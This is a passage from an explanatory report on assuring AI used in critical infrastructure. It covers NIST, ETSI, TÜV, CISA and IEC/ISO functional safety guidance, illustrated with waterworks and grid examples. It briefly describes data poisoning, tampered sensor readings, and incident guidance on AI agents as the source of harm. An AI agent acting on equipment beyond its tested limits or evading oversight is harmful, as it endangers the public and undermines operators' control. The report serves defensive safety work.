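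This simple metric is an illustration. If the nine missing combinations are all the winter ones, the model has been trained on few photos of snow, although 75 per cent coverage may look respectable. The company also had to choose the characteristics and the minimum of 50 itself. The metric does not detect poisoning either, because a photo with a false label counts as much as a correctly labelled one.

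ETSI's technical report TR 104 180 is a shorter alternative. It defines 18 metrics for data quality and gives the formula for each, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. The metrics cover basic properties such as completeness and accuracy, as well as usability, fairness and privacy. An operator with a small team may find 18 formulas more practical for checking a supplier's data than 143 metrics and methods.

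### Who decides what is good enough?

Anyone applying the Fraunhofer catalogue must decide where the application ends, how serious a failure would be, which risks count, what level of risk is acceptable, which test data are fair and which gaps to excuse. The developer usually makes most of these decisions first. If the grid company allowed its model to miss 15 per cent of the cracks instead of 5, the model could miss six a year, and a cable would fall about once in eight years instead of once in 25. This weaker model could also pass if the justification sounded confident enough.

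Poretschkin and colleagues left out fixed thresholds on purpose, because a number that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. They illustrate this with machine translation, where a common quality score runs from 0 to 100. A German standardisation roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

As a safeguard, the developer has to explain why each metric and target suits the application, and an expert then judges whether the explanation is plausible, complete and appropriate. The expert can also run independent tests, which provide more assurance than the developer's own results.

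This answers the demand for universal thresholds well, but only if a competent outsider reads the justification. Because providers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own systems, the first critical reader may be an authority investigating after an accident. The argument also doesn't rule out thresholds for a narrow field. Grid companies, for example, could agree on a maximum miss rate for cracked insulators, because their lines and the consequences of a failure are similar.

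Until they do, the operator can set the target itself. A grid company that buys the inspection system should write the highest acceptable miss rate into the tender, before any supplier knows its own test result. It should also keep back test photos of its own lines that no supplier has seen. Both steps cost little compared with a full assessment, and they let the operator, not the seller, make the two most influential choices, the target and the test data.

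Many companies do not yet test their AI applications against a catalogue. The TÜV-Verband and the BSI (2026), in *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*, surveyed more than 500 German companies with at least 20 employees. Of those that use AI, 52 per cent test applications for security and other criteria before use, and 40 per cent log or monitor their AI use. Even a catalogue with modest targets would be an improvement for the rest.

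### The TÜV programme

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect everything from cars to lifts, plan to offer the outside check that self-assessment lacks. Their joint certification programme for AI starts regular operation in 2027, ap Verlag reported in November 2026. Two months earlier, the TÜV-Verband (2026), in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, had still planned the launch for the end of 2026. Companies can choose between three separate certifications:

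- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements. It is only for systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class.
- **AI Risk Coverage** is open to all systems. Assessors examine the risks of the specific use and check, from documents and on site at the manufacturer, how the manufacturer limits them.
- **AI Assurance** adds independent technical tests of selected properties, such as how the system reacts to unexpected inputs.

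A buyer can learn little from "TÜV-certified" alone, because the depth of the evidence differs so much. A grid company should find out which of the three a supplier holds and for which use. For the inspection system, only AI Assurance would include independent tests of the model, and the company would still need to know whether missed cracks were among the selected properties. AI Core Check may not be available, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not make clear whether a system that looks for dangerous wear is high-risk.

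The TÜV organisations piloted the programme with the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, which works in care advice. They call the pilot a success and are using what they learned to revise the criteria. The announcements do not include test results, failure rates or prices. None of the three partners runs a power grid or a waterworks, so the first infrastructure customers will be testing the programme as well as their own systems.

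People seem to want independent checks of AI. In a survey of 1,009 people that the TÜV-Verband commissioned in autumn 2026, 55 per cent said they most trusted independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and 6 per cent said manufacturers. The association represents companies that sell such tests, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

The TÜV programme will have some competition for AI below the high-risk threshold, for which the MISSION KI project has developed a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal. Fraunhofer and the TÜV organisations' own AI laboratory took part, according to *MISSION KI*, a page by the German electrical engineering association VDE. A small supplier could start with the standard and portal, and pay for outside tests once a customer requires them.

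## What do the US frameworks ask of an infrastructure operator?

The federal AI frameworks are not legally binding on private operators. Binding rules such as the NERC CIP standards for the power grid were not written for AI, and the AI documents come mostly from NIST, which has no power to enforce them. Operators who choose to follow the AI frameworks will assign responsibility for each AI system, find out what could go wrong with it, protect and test it, and plan for its failure.

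NIST's four main documents run from the general to the specific. A waterworks with a model that predicts pump failures could use them like this:

| Document | Possible use at the waterworks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Deciding whether to rely on the model, and under what conditions | Published in 2023; under revision |
| Cyber AI Profile | Deciding which security work to do first | Preliminary draft |
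| SP 800-53 control overlays | Adapting single measures, such as vulnerability scans, to the model | Outline of one overlay |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Telling the supplier how the model has to behave in a plant | Concept note |

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) appeared in January 2023 and applies to any organisation and any kind of AI. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and "secure and resilient" is only one of them. The others include safety, reliability, explainability and privacy. The framework has four functions:

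- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and deal with suppliers. This function supports the other three. The waterworks would name the person who answers for the pump model.
- **Map:** describe the system's purpose and setting and what could go wrong. The waterworks would record which pumps the model covers and what happens if it misses a failure.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks. The waterworks would count missed failures and false alarms.
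- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and plan for incidents. The waterworks would decide when its technicians stop trusting the model and go back to fixed inspection dates.

The functions in NIST's framework break down into 72 outcomes. One is that staff can override or switch off a system that no longer behaves as intended. Another is that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. Both suit a waterworks, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the framework sets no limit on missed pump failures.

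NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those deletions would barely change how the framework applies to a pump model, but NIST could also change other parts.

### The Cyber AI Profile

Many operators already organise their security work by NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, keep this structure and add advice on AI in three focus areas:

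- **Secure** covers the protection of the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- **Defend** covers the use of AI for cyber defence, such as sorting security alerts.
- **Thwart** covers protection against attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or find weaknesses faster. It matters even to an operator that uses no AI at all.

Each outcome has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each focus area. Foundational outcomes are still important but less urgent. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it.

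Outcome ID.RA-01, for example, is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. It has priority 1 in all three focus areas. The last column shows how a waterworks might apply the advice:

| Focus area | AI-specific advice | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Track new kinds of vulnerability, such as inputs designed to mislead a model | Record that the pump model misses failures when vibration rises very slowly |
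| Defend | Include attacks on AI-based defences, and follow recent threat reports | Test whether the intrusion detector overlooks commands that an attacker has spaced out |
| Thwart | Find and fix vulnerabilities faster, because attackers may use AI to exploit them | Shorten the deadline for patching the remote-access server |

For many outcomes, the draft states only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. It is more useful where AI breaks an assumption behind those practices. For instance, restoring an earlier version is a normal response to faulty software, but Megas and colleagues point out that older versions of a model may share the newly discovered weakness. A waterworks that relies on rollback may therefore need a fallback that doesn't use the model.

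An operator with a small security team can hardly work through 106 outcomes three times, so the priority 1 outcomes under Secure are a sensible place to start. They include knowing which services depend on AI, keeping an inventory of training data and its origin, giving AI systems their own traceable identities, and monitoring the systems' inputs and outputs.

Some priorities need changing for a plant. Protecting data in transit has priority 3 in all three focus areas, but a waterworks should give it a higher priority. Many industrial devices send their readings unencrypted, so an attacker who changes the readings between a sensor and the historian can poison a model without touching the stored data. Priority 3 may be reasonable for an office with encrypted connections.

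The draft is also limited to cybersecurity. It doesn't cover a pump model that fails because the waterworks replaced its pumps, unless the failure involves security.

NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It appears not to have released a later draft as of early December 2026. The draft may still affect operators, because courts and regulators need some measure of reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark.

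### The control overlays

The Cyber AI Profile lists matching controls from SP 800-53 for each outcome. For ID.RA-01, these include RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning. The overlays are meant to explain how to apply such controls to AI.

An overlay is a control list adapted to one technology or setting. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, its makers can select controls from the catalogue, change their wording, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to do something. NIST plans overlays for five use cases:

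- adapting and using generative AI, such as an LLM assistant;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts with little human supervision;
- using several agents that work together;
- developing AI systems.

NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for a workshop in January. To build it, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy with SP 800-53 controls, identifies the controls that organisations should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. The two use cases are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures, creates work orders and learns from which repairs prove necessary. The waterworks' pump model fits this description closely.

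#### What the outline adds to one control

RA-05 already requires organisations to scan their systems for vulnerabilities. The outline adapts it as follows:

| Part of the control | SP 800-53 | Addition for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency the organisation chooses, and when new vulnerabilities become known | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
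| What to scan | The system and the applications on it | Machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |
| Related attacks | None named | Poisoning of the training data or the model |

The outline doesn't define a "significant" change, so the waterworks must decide whether monthly retraining counts as one, as it must for "major" updates under the ETSI baseline. If it does, the waterworks must scan the model at least 12 times a year. If not, a year could pass between scans, depending on the interval the waterworks has chosen.

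A scan also offers less protection against poisoning than the last row suggests. It may find a known flaw in a library through which an attacker could reach the model, but it won't detect false vibration readings. To guard against those, the waterworks needs other controls, such as accepting data only from trusted sources. NIST lists this control among 48 further candidates that have no AI-specific text yet. The same list includes fail-safe procedures, which matter far more in a pumping station than in recruitment.

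#### How much is new?

The outline describes 11 controls in detail. NIST proposes a value for only one of them, RA-05, and does not change the requirement itself in any of them. The rest of the tailoring is explanation. For example, NIST warns in the text on impact analysis that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

Even so, an operator would have new work, because six of the 11 controls are not in the baseline that NIST assumes. One of the six requires the organisation to set quality metrics and not to deploy a model that misses them. Another requires it to test whether an attacker could extract information about the model or its training data.

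NIST assumes that the AI system has "moderate" impact and that the organisation has already implemented the matching baseline of 287 controls and enhancements. This assumption is a problem for infrastructure. Under the federal classification, impact is "high" if a security failure could kill people or cause other severe harm. A model that only schedules pump maintenance may well be moderate, but one that controls chlorine dosing probably isn't. A small utility may have implemented only a fraction of the baseline. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. An operator would also need the separate overlay for plant systems in SP 800-82, NIST's guide to OT security.

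The project is late. NIST planned to publish drafts of the general introduction and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page, updated on 20 October, still has only the January outline. The attack taxonomy behind the overlays is also changing, and NIST will have to align the overlays with the new edition. NIST (2026) released a draft of that edition on 9 November, with a focus on attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

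For operators that rent computing power, NIST has also drafted SP 800-239 on the security of AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among the data centre operator, its tenants and the model owners, and focuses mostly on the data centre operator. Parts of the final text could end up in procurement requirements, as SP 800-53 did, according to the article.

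### The Homeland Security documents of 2024

None of the NIST texts discussed so far was written specifically for infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security tried to fill that gap in 2024 with two voluntary documents.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidelines use the four functions of the AI RMF and sort risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. The Cyber AI Profile now covers attacks that use AI under Thwart and attacks on AI systems under Secure, but it leaves out failures that don't involve an attacker.

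In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security added a framework that divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. It drew up the framework with an advisory board of company executives, officials and civil society representatives. Under the framework, operators should account for AI in their cybersecurity, protect customer data when adapting models, tell the public how they use AI, and share performance results with developers.

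President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the guidelines and told federal agencies to take steps towards making suitable parts of them mandatory. That plan ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. At about the same time, Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the AI board. Operators can still use both documents as background, but CISA's joint guide on AI in OT is newer and more specific to plants.

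### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST returned to the subject on 7 April 2026 with a two-page concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which proposes applying the AI RMF to infrastructure, across IT, OT and industrial control systems. The profile is meant to point operators to suitable risk management practices and then help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. A small utility that buys all its AI may find the help with requirements more useful, because it could put ready-made ones into a tender.

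The note stresses several properties that office software seldom needs:

- **Deterministic behaviour** means that the same input always produces the same output. This makes faults easier to reproduce, although a deterministic model can also be wrong every time.
- **Graceful degradation** means that a system loses performance step by step instead of collapsing. If three of 20 sensors fail, for example, a leak detector might keep watching the rest of the network and show staff which streets it no longer covers.
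- **Fail-safe operation** means that a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state.
- **Rigorous testing** covers evaluation, validation and verification of the whole system, including the parts without AI.

Sheh and Stanley also call for explainable outputs and for resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. They want the profile to take account of old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited resources. Their eight example systems show how broad the profile could become:

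| AI system | Features that could make it more trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Agents that respond to cyber incidents | Tested limits on what they may do |
| Plant monitoring | Resistance to manipulated inputs; monitoring for conditions outside the verified range |
| Diagnostic assistants | Deterministic recommendations with reasons that an auditor can trace |
| Prediction and maintenance of system stability | Models that combine learning with physics and logic; verifiable performance guarantees |
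| Autonomous robots and vehicles | Several types of sensor, redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers |
| Simulations that help manage data centres | Continued operation in emergencies without overloading local utilities |
| Optimisation systems | Graceful degradation and alerts to human supervisors |
| Compliance and risk monitoring | Transparent results and human oversight |

Some of these features are ordinary engineering. For example, a fail-safe controller for a robot can be conventional software that stops the machine whatever the AI recommends. It is much harder to obtain verifiable guarantees for a model that helps keep a power grid stable, and such guarantees hold only under stated conditions. An operator that receives one should check whether those conditions include storms, failed sensors and deliberate attacks.

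The note contains no thresholds, test methods or timetable. It also leaves open when a plant needs deterministic behaviour and when a fail-safe controller around a less predictable model is enough. Sheh and Stanley ask operators and others which uses of AI are emerging, which existing policies need reinterpreting, where current guidance is confusing or contradictory, and which standards the profile should align with. The underlying AI RMF could also change while NIST writes the profile.

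On its web page for the *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, NIST invites operators to join a mailing list and discussion group. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile as of early December 2026. An operator with old controllers or remote pumping stations therefore still has a chance to influence the text before NIST fixes its structure.

### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

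The presidential order that renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS dates from 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in their communications and policy documents. It does not require them to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The AI RMF and the Cyber AI Profile therefore keep their names for now.

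The new federal term "super intelligence" (SI) can mislead readers, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the term covers the same technologies in federal documents as the existing legal definition of AI. Even a simple pump model can therefore count as SI. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI. Until the terminology is settled, operators should search for NIST documents under both names and define both in their contracts.

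The new vocabulary already appears in incident guidance. According to the National Law Review, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 that distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from an "SI control incident", in which an AI agent is the source. The two can overlap. NIST is considering a similar division for SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one planned part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

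## What changes when AI can act on physical equipment?

A person can catch an AI system's mistakes when it only gives advice, but if the system can change the speed of a pump or open a breaker, a mistake reaches the equipment directly, sometimes within seconds. The operator then has to show that the plant stays safe even when the AI is wrong. Safety engineers know how to do this for conventional controls, but many of their methods don't work for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

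A waterworks might let a model control its pumps. The model forecasts demand and schedules most of the pumping for when electricity is cheap. In this example, the pressure in the mains has to stay between 3 and 6 bar. Upper floors lose their water supply if the pressure falls below that range, and old pipes may burst if it rises above it.

### What nine agencies advise

CISA and eight partner agencies published a joint guide to AI in operational technology (OT) on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider its use in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The principles are general, but many of the measures under them are specific.

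The operator should first ask whether it needs AI at all. The agencies describe a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and limits, such as using no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth to collect the data. A waterworks that did the same exercise might find that it could get most of the savings with a timer and a table of electricity prices.

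If the operator does choose AI, the agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the model, ideally through a one-way transfer, so that the model needs no standing access to the OT network. An attacker who takes over the model then has no open route to the pumps. This works well for a forecast, but a model that sets pump speeds has to send commands back into the plant. The waterworks can run the model inside the OT network or build a narrow return path that carries only the requested speed to a controller that checks it, though both options give up some of the protection.

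Many plants will get AI inside their network without planning to, because vendors build it into control systems. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following IEC 62443 have little to fear from embedded AI, because network zones block any communication the plant has not allowed. Those zones should stop a model from sending data to its vendor, but they don't stop it from sending a wrong speed to a pump in the same zone.

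The operator should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. The agencies give no values, so the waterworks has to choose its own. It could switch back when:

- the pressure stays outside 3.5 to 5.5 bar for more than 30 seconds;
- the latest measurements are more than ten seconds old;
- demand is higher than any value in the training data.

The conventional controller should then stay in control until an engineer has found the cause, because otherwise the plant could keep switching between it and the model. Incident plans also need to explain how to bypass or replace the model, and staff need practice in running the pumps without it.

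### The limits of human approval

The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Staff can handle each recommendation from an AI system through the plant's existing change procedure, but if the system acts on its own, the operator has to build in points where a person can intervene.

Some processes move too fast for a person to approve each action. If a pressure surge can burst a pipe within 20 seconds, a request for approval on an operator's screen comes too late. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports.

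The person who approves a command also relies on what the screen shows. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* describes an April 2026 US government advisory on Iran-affiliated attackers who tampered with the project files of industrial controllers and altered operators' displays, causing disruptions and financial losses. A person who sees false readings may approve a dangerous command in good faith. CISA and its partners therefore suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses.

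### Vendors, tests and missing standards

Besides the contract clauses on disclosure and switching AI off, the agencies want operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Operators should also find out where the vendor hosts the model, whether the vendor may train on plant data, and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The last question is the most urgent for the pump model, because if it needs the vendor's cloud, an internet outage disrupts the water supply.

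The operator should test the model in stages, starting on separate test equipment, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. The next stage is a more realistic system that connects real hardware but doesn't supply any customers. The model should enter the live plant only after both stages, and testing should continue there. For example, the waterworks could let the model calculate pump speeds for a few months without sending them to the pumps, and compare them with the speeds the conventional controller set.

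The guide's firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This is partly because they can hallucinate, and partly because designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT, and they caution that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of infrastructure. The three ETSI documents they recommend, including the baseline, are about security, and none is a functional safety standard. An operator who follows all three still has to work out what happens to equipment such as pumps when the model is wrong.

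NIST could have filled part of this gap in SP 800-82, its guide to OT security. In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on technologies in OT, including AI and machine learning. NIST released the draft of the fourth revision on 21 September, with comments open until 30 November. The announcement of that draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists changes that include more on water systems, freight rail and building automation, a structure based on the Cybersecurity Framework, and advice on network monitoring. It does not list AI, so operators should not count on the revision for rules on AI control.

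### One true alarm in a hundred

CISA's advice to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults becomes more important when an alarm triggers an action. Assume that a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal readings, and that one reading in 10,000 is a real fault. A million readings then produce these results:

| | Readings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
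| Real faults | 100 | 99 |
| Normal readings | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in a hundred. If the detector takes one reading a minute and stops the pump automatically, false alarms would stop the pump about 14 times a day, although a real fault occurs only about once a week. Each stop and restart wears the pump and sends a pressure wave through the pipes, so the detector could damage the equipment it is meant to protect.

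Catching more faults would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the detector caught every fault, only 100 of its 10,099 alarms would be true. To make half of the alarms true, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

Adding a second check is often easier. If another sensor with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm before the pump stops, about 98 true and 100 false alarms remain. The waterworks misses one more fault in a hundred but avoids 99 per cent of the needless stops. This works only if the two checks err independently, and two models trained on the same data tend to misjudge the same readings.

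### How engineers measure functional safety

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. Standards derived from it include IEC 61511 for the process industry and IEC 62061 for machinery (*AI at work*, 2021). Under these standards, engineers identify each hazard, decide how far they must reduce its risk, and assign the reduction to a safety function. At the waterworks, one hazard is a burst main. The safety function is a trip, a device that cuts the power to the pumps when the pressure reaches 7 bar.

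The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The higher the level, the less often a safety function may fail dangerously. The standard limits the chance of dangerous failure per use for functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that it needs more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequently used functions) | Failure-free hours needed to show the hourly limit |
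|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

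The last column, which isn't part of the standard, shows how long someone would have to test a system to prove the upper limit of the hourly range by observation alone. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that gives such a run a 5 per cent chance. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, so showing a rate below one in a million per hour takes about three million failure-free hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the test must last about 4.7 million hours.

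A supplier can pool operating hours from many plants. A thousand identical pump controllers would together reach three million hours in about four months. But they all run the same model, so their hours are not fully independent evidence. An unusual frost, for example, could expose the same flaw in every controller.

Retraining also restarts the count of operating hours, because a retrained model is a new model. A model used at one waterworks and retrained every month runs for about 730 hours per version. Even a month without failures would show only that the model fails less often than about once every ten days.

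Conventional systems don't have to pass such a test either. Engineers calculate the risk of random hardware failure from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and valves. They deal with design mistakes by following a prescribed development process that links each requirement to a piece of the design and each piece to a test. A trip that compares one pressure reading with one limit is simple enough to check completely. A learned model has no known component failure rates for its decisions, and its design can't be checked line by line.

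### Why learned models fit badly

ISO and IEC examined the functional safety of AI systems in a joint technical report, TR 5469. When that report appeared, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

In machine learning, the training data largely replace a written specification of what the system should do, so an assessor cannot trace a decision back to a requirement. The data may also omit the most important cases. For example, a waterworks with ten years of records may have none from a day when a main burst while firefighters were drawing water.

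Corrections are also hard to isolate. In conventional software, engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. If the waterworks retrains its model with data on frozen pipes, the model may also behave differently in summer, so the engineers have to repeat the tests for every other risk.

Testing also covers less of a neural network than of ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software can work through the program's branches, which correspond roughly to parts of the task, but a network's parameters have no such correspondence. Explanation tools can help engineers find faults, but TR 5469 warns that explaining some layers of a network doesn't justify calling the whole network safe. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology.

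Statistical tests are still useful. The technical report suggests selecting test events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency, so that the test data includes a larger share of rare but serious events. The waterworks would then simulate hundreds of burst mains and few quiet nights. This finds dangerous weaknesses sooner, but the share of failed tests no longer equals the failure rate in daily operation. The waterworks has to correct for this difference before it reports a failure rate, and that rate is reliable only if the plant continues to resemble the test data.

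### Sorting AI by use and by technology

ISO and IEC's answer depends on how the system uses AI, so they propose that engineers first classify that use on a scale from A1 to D. The last column gives illustrative examples for the waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A model decides when to trip the pumps |
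| A2 | Part of the safety system, but doesn't decide automatically | A model checks whether the trip's pressure sensor is ageing |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code for the trip |
| B2 | Helps with development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model sets the pump speeds |
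| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A model forecasts next month's electricity bill |

AI technology can be sorted into three classes by how well existing functional safety standards cover it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under those standards, such as a simple formula with parameters that an engineer set by hand. For class II, the standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap. For class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. Deep learning models usually belong in class II or III, even if the software library they run on belongs in class I.

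The two scales together determine what engineers can do. Existing standards suffice for class I at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. In 2024, TR 5469 identified no suitable approach for class III at those levels. At level D, the usual methods of risk reduction are enough for any technology, and this is the only level where a model may keep learning while it runs.

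This classification is a sensible start, but the line between class II and class III depends on whether someone can argue convincingly that the additional methods work. For a neural network in a safety function, that judgement decides whether the project can go ahead. The supplier has an interest in reaching class II, so the operator should ask an independent safety assessor to review the argument.

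Level C deserves more attention than its position near the bottom of the scale suggests. Suppose the conventional controller lets the pressure reach 7 bar once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in 100. A main then bursts about once in 1,000 years. If a new model drives the pressure to 7 bar once a month, the plant depends on the trip 120 times as often, and a main bursts about once in eight years even though the trip is as reliable as before. An operator that relies on a conventional safety system therefore still has to measure how often the AI makes that system necessary.

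### A simple system that limits the AI

In the usual design, engineers don't try to prove that the model is safe. They surround it with conventional components that they can verify. For the pumps, the arrangement could look like this:

1. An input check rejects readings that are missing, implausible or unlike the training data.
2. The model proposes a pump speed.
3. A limiter compares the proposal with the range that is safe in the current situation, and corrects it if necessary.
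4. A conventional controller takes over if the plant crosses one of the fallback thresholds.
5. The independent trip cuts the power at 7 bar, using its own sensor.

The advantage is that the safety argument can rest on the limiter, the conventional controller and the trip, which are small enough to assess with established methods. ISO and IEC describe limiters, backup controllers and voting between several models as possible designs, and operators can combine them.

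If the limits are too tight, the model does little more than follow them, and the waterworks gains nothing from having it. Fixed limits may also be too weak for equipment with momentum. Water in a long main keeps moving after a pump stops, and the resulting pressure wave can exceed 6 bar even though every command was within the allowed range. Engineers therefore calculate the conditions from which the conventional controller can still bring the plant back to safety, and control passes to it before the plant leaves those conditions.

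The model's own confidence is a poor signal for when to hand over control, because a model can be confident and wrong. Models that vote on a decision can also agree on a wrong answer if they share data and design. Using different training data, development teams or sensors makes it less likely that they will make the same mistakes.

A human supervisor can help but may also add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down because of black ice. The driver doesn't notice the ice, finds the car's caution puzzling, and takes over at the worst moment. The report suggests giving supervisors a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each choice.

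The limiter also has to keep working if the model is attacked. If both run on the same computer, an intruder can change the model and disable the limiter in one step. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency urged owners of OT in defence and national security to verify users, devices and communications continuously, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. For the pumps, this means the controller should check every command, even one from the waterworks' own model server.

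The design assumes that the plant has a safe state. If a water pump is switched off, a reservoir can usually supply the town for a while. A power grid has no comparable safe state, because disconnecting customers is the harm the operator wants to avoid. Switching off a ventilator in intensive care would likewise harm the patient. In such cases the fallback has to keep working for as long as the AI is out of service, so it needs nearly the same capacity as the system it replaces.

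### A hydrogen leak as a test case

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) applied TR 5469 to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can ignite once it makes up 4 per cent of the air. At that point an automatic emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps, which is safe but expensive and disruptive. The researchers wanted to warn staff earlier. A detailed physical simulation of a leak takes hours, but their AI takes seconds to estimate the leak rate from the first sensor readings and forecast how the gas will spread.

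The AI's concentration forecast includes confidence bounds, so staff can see how far to trust it. An input check and a separate monitor watch the AI, and a person can override it. The emergency shutdown uses conventional logic and works whatever the AI predicts. In tests, the forecast's average error was less than twice the precision of the sensors. However, the data came from experiments in a rectangular channel, because no open data set exists for a ship's tank room.

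Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D, but level C may fit better. The warning is meant to let staff act before the shutdown is necessary, so it changes how often the plant needs the shutdown. ISO and IEC give an AI technique with this effect as their example of level C. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both. At level C, the system would have to meet additional safety requirements and could not keep learning in operation. Specialists can disagree about the level of a system that only gives advice, so suppliers of AI that controls equipment will also have plenty of room to interpret the levels.

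### The successor, TS 22440

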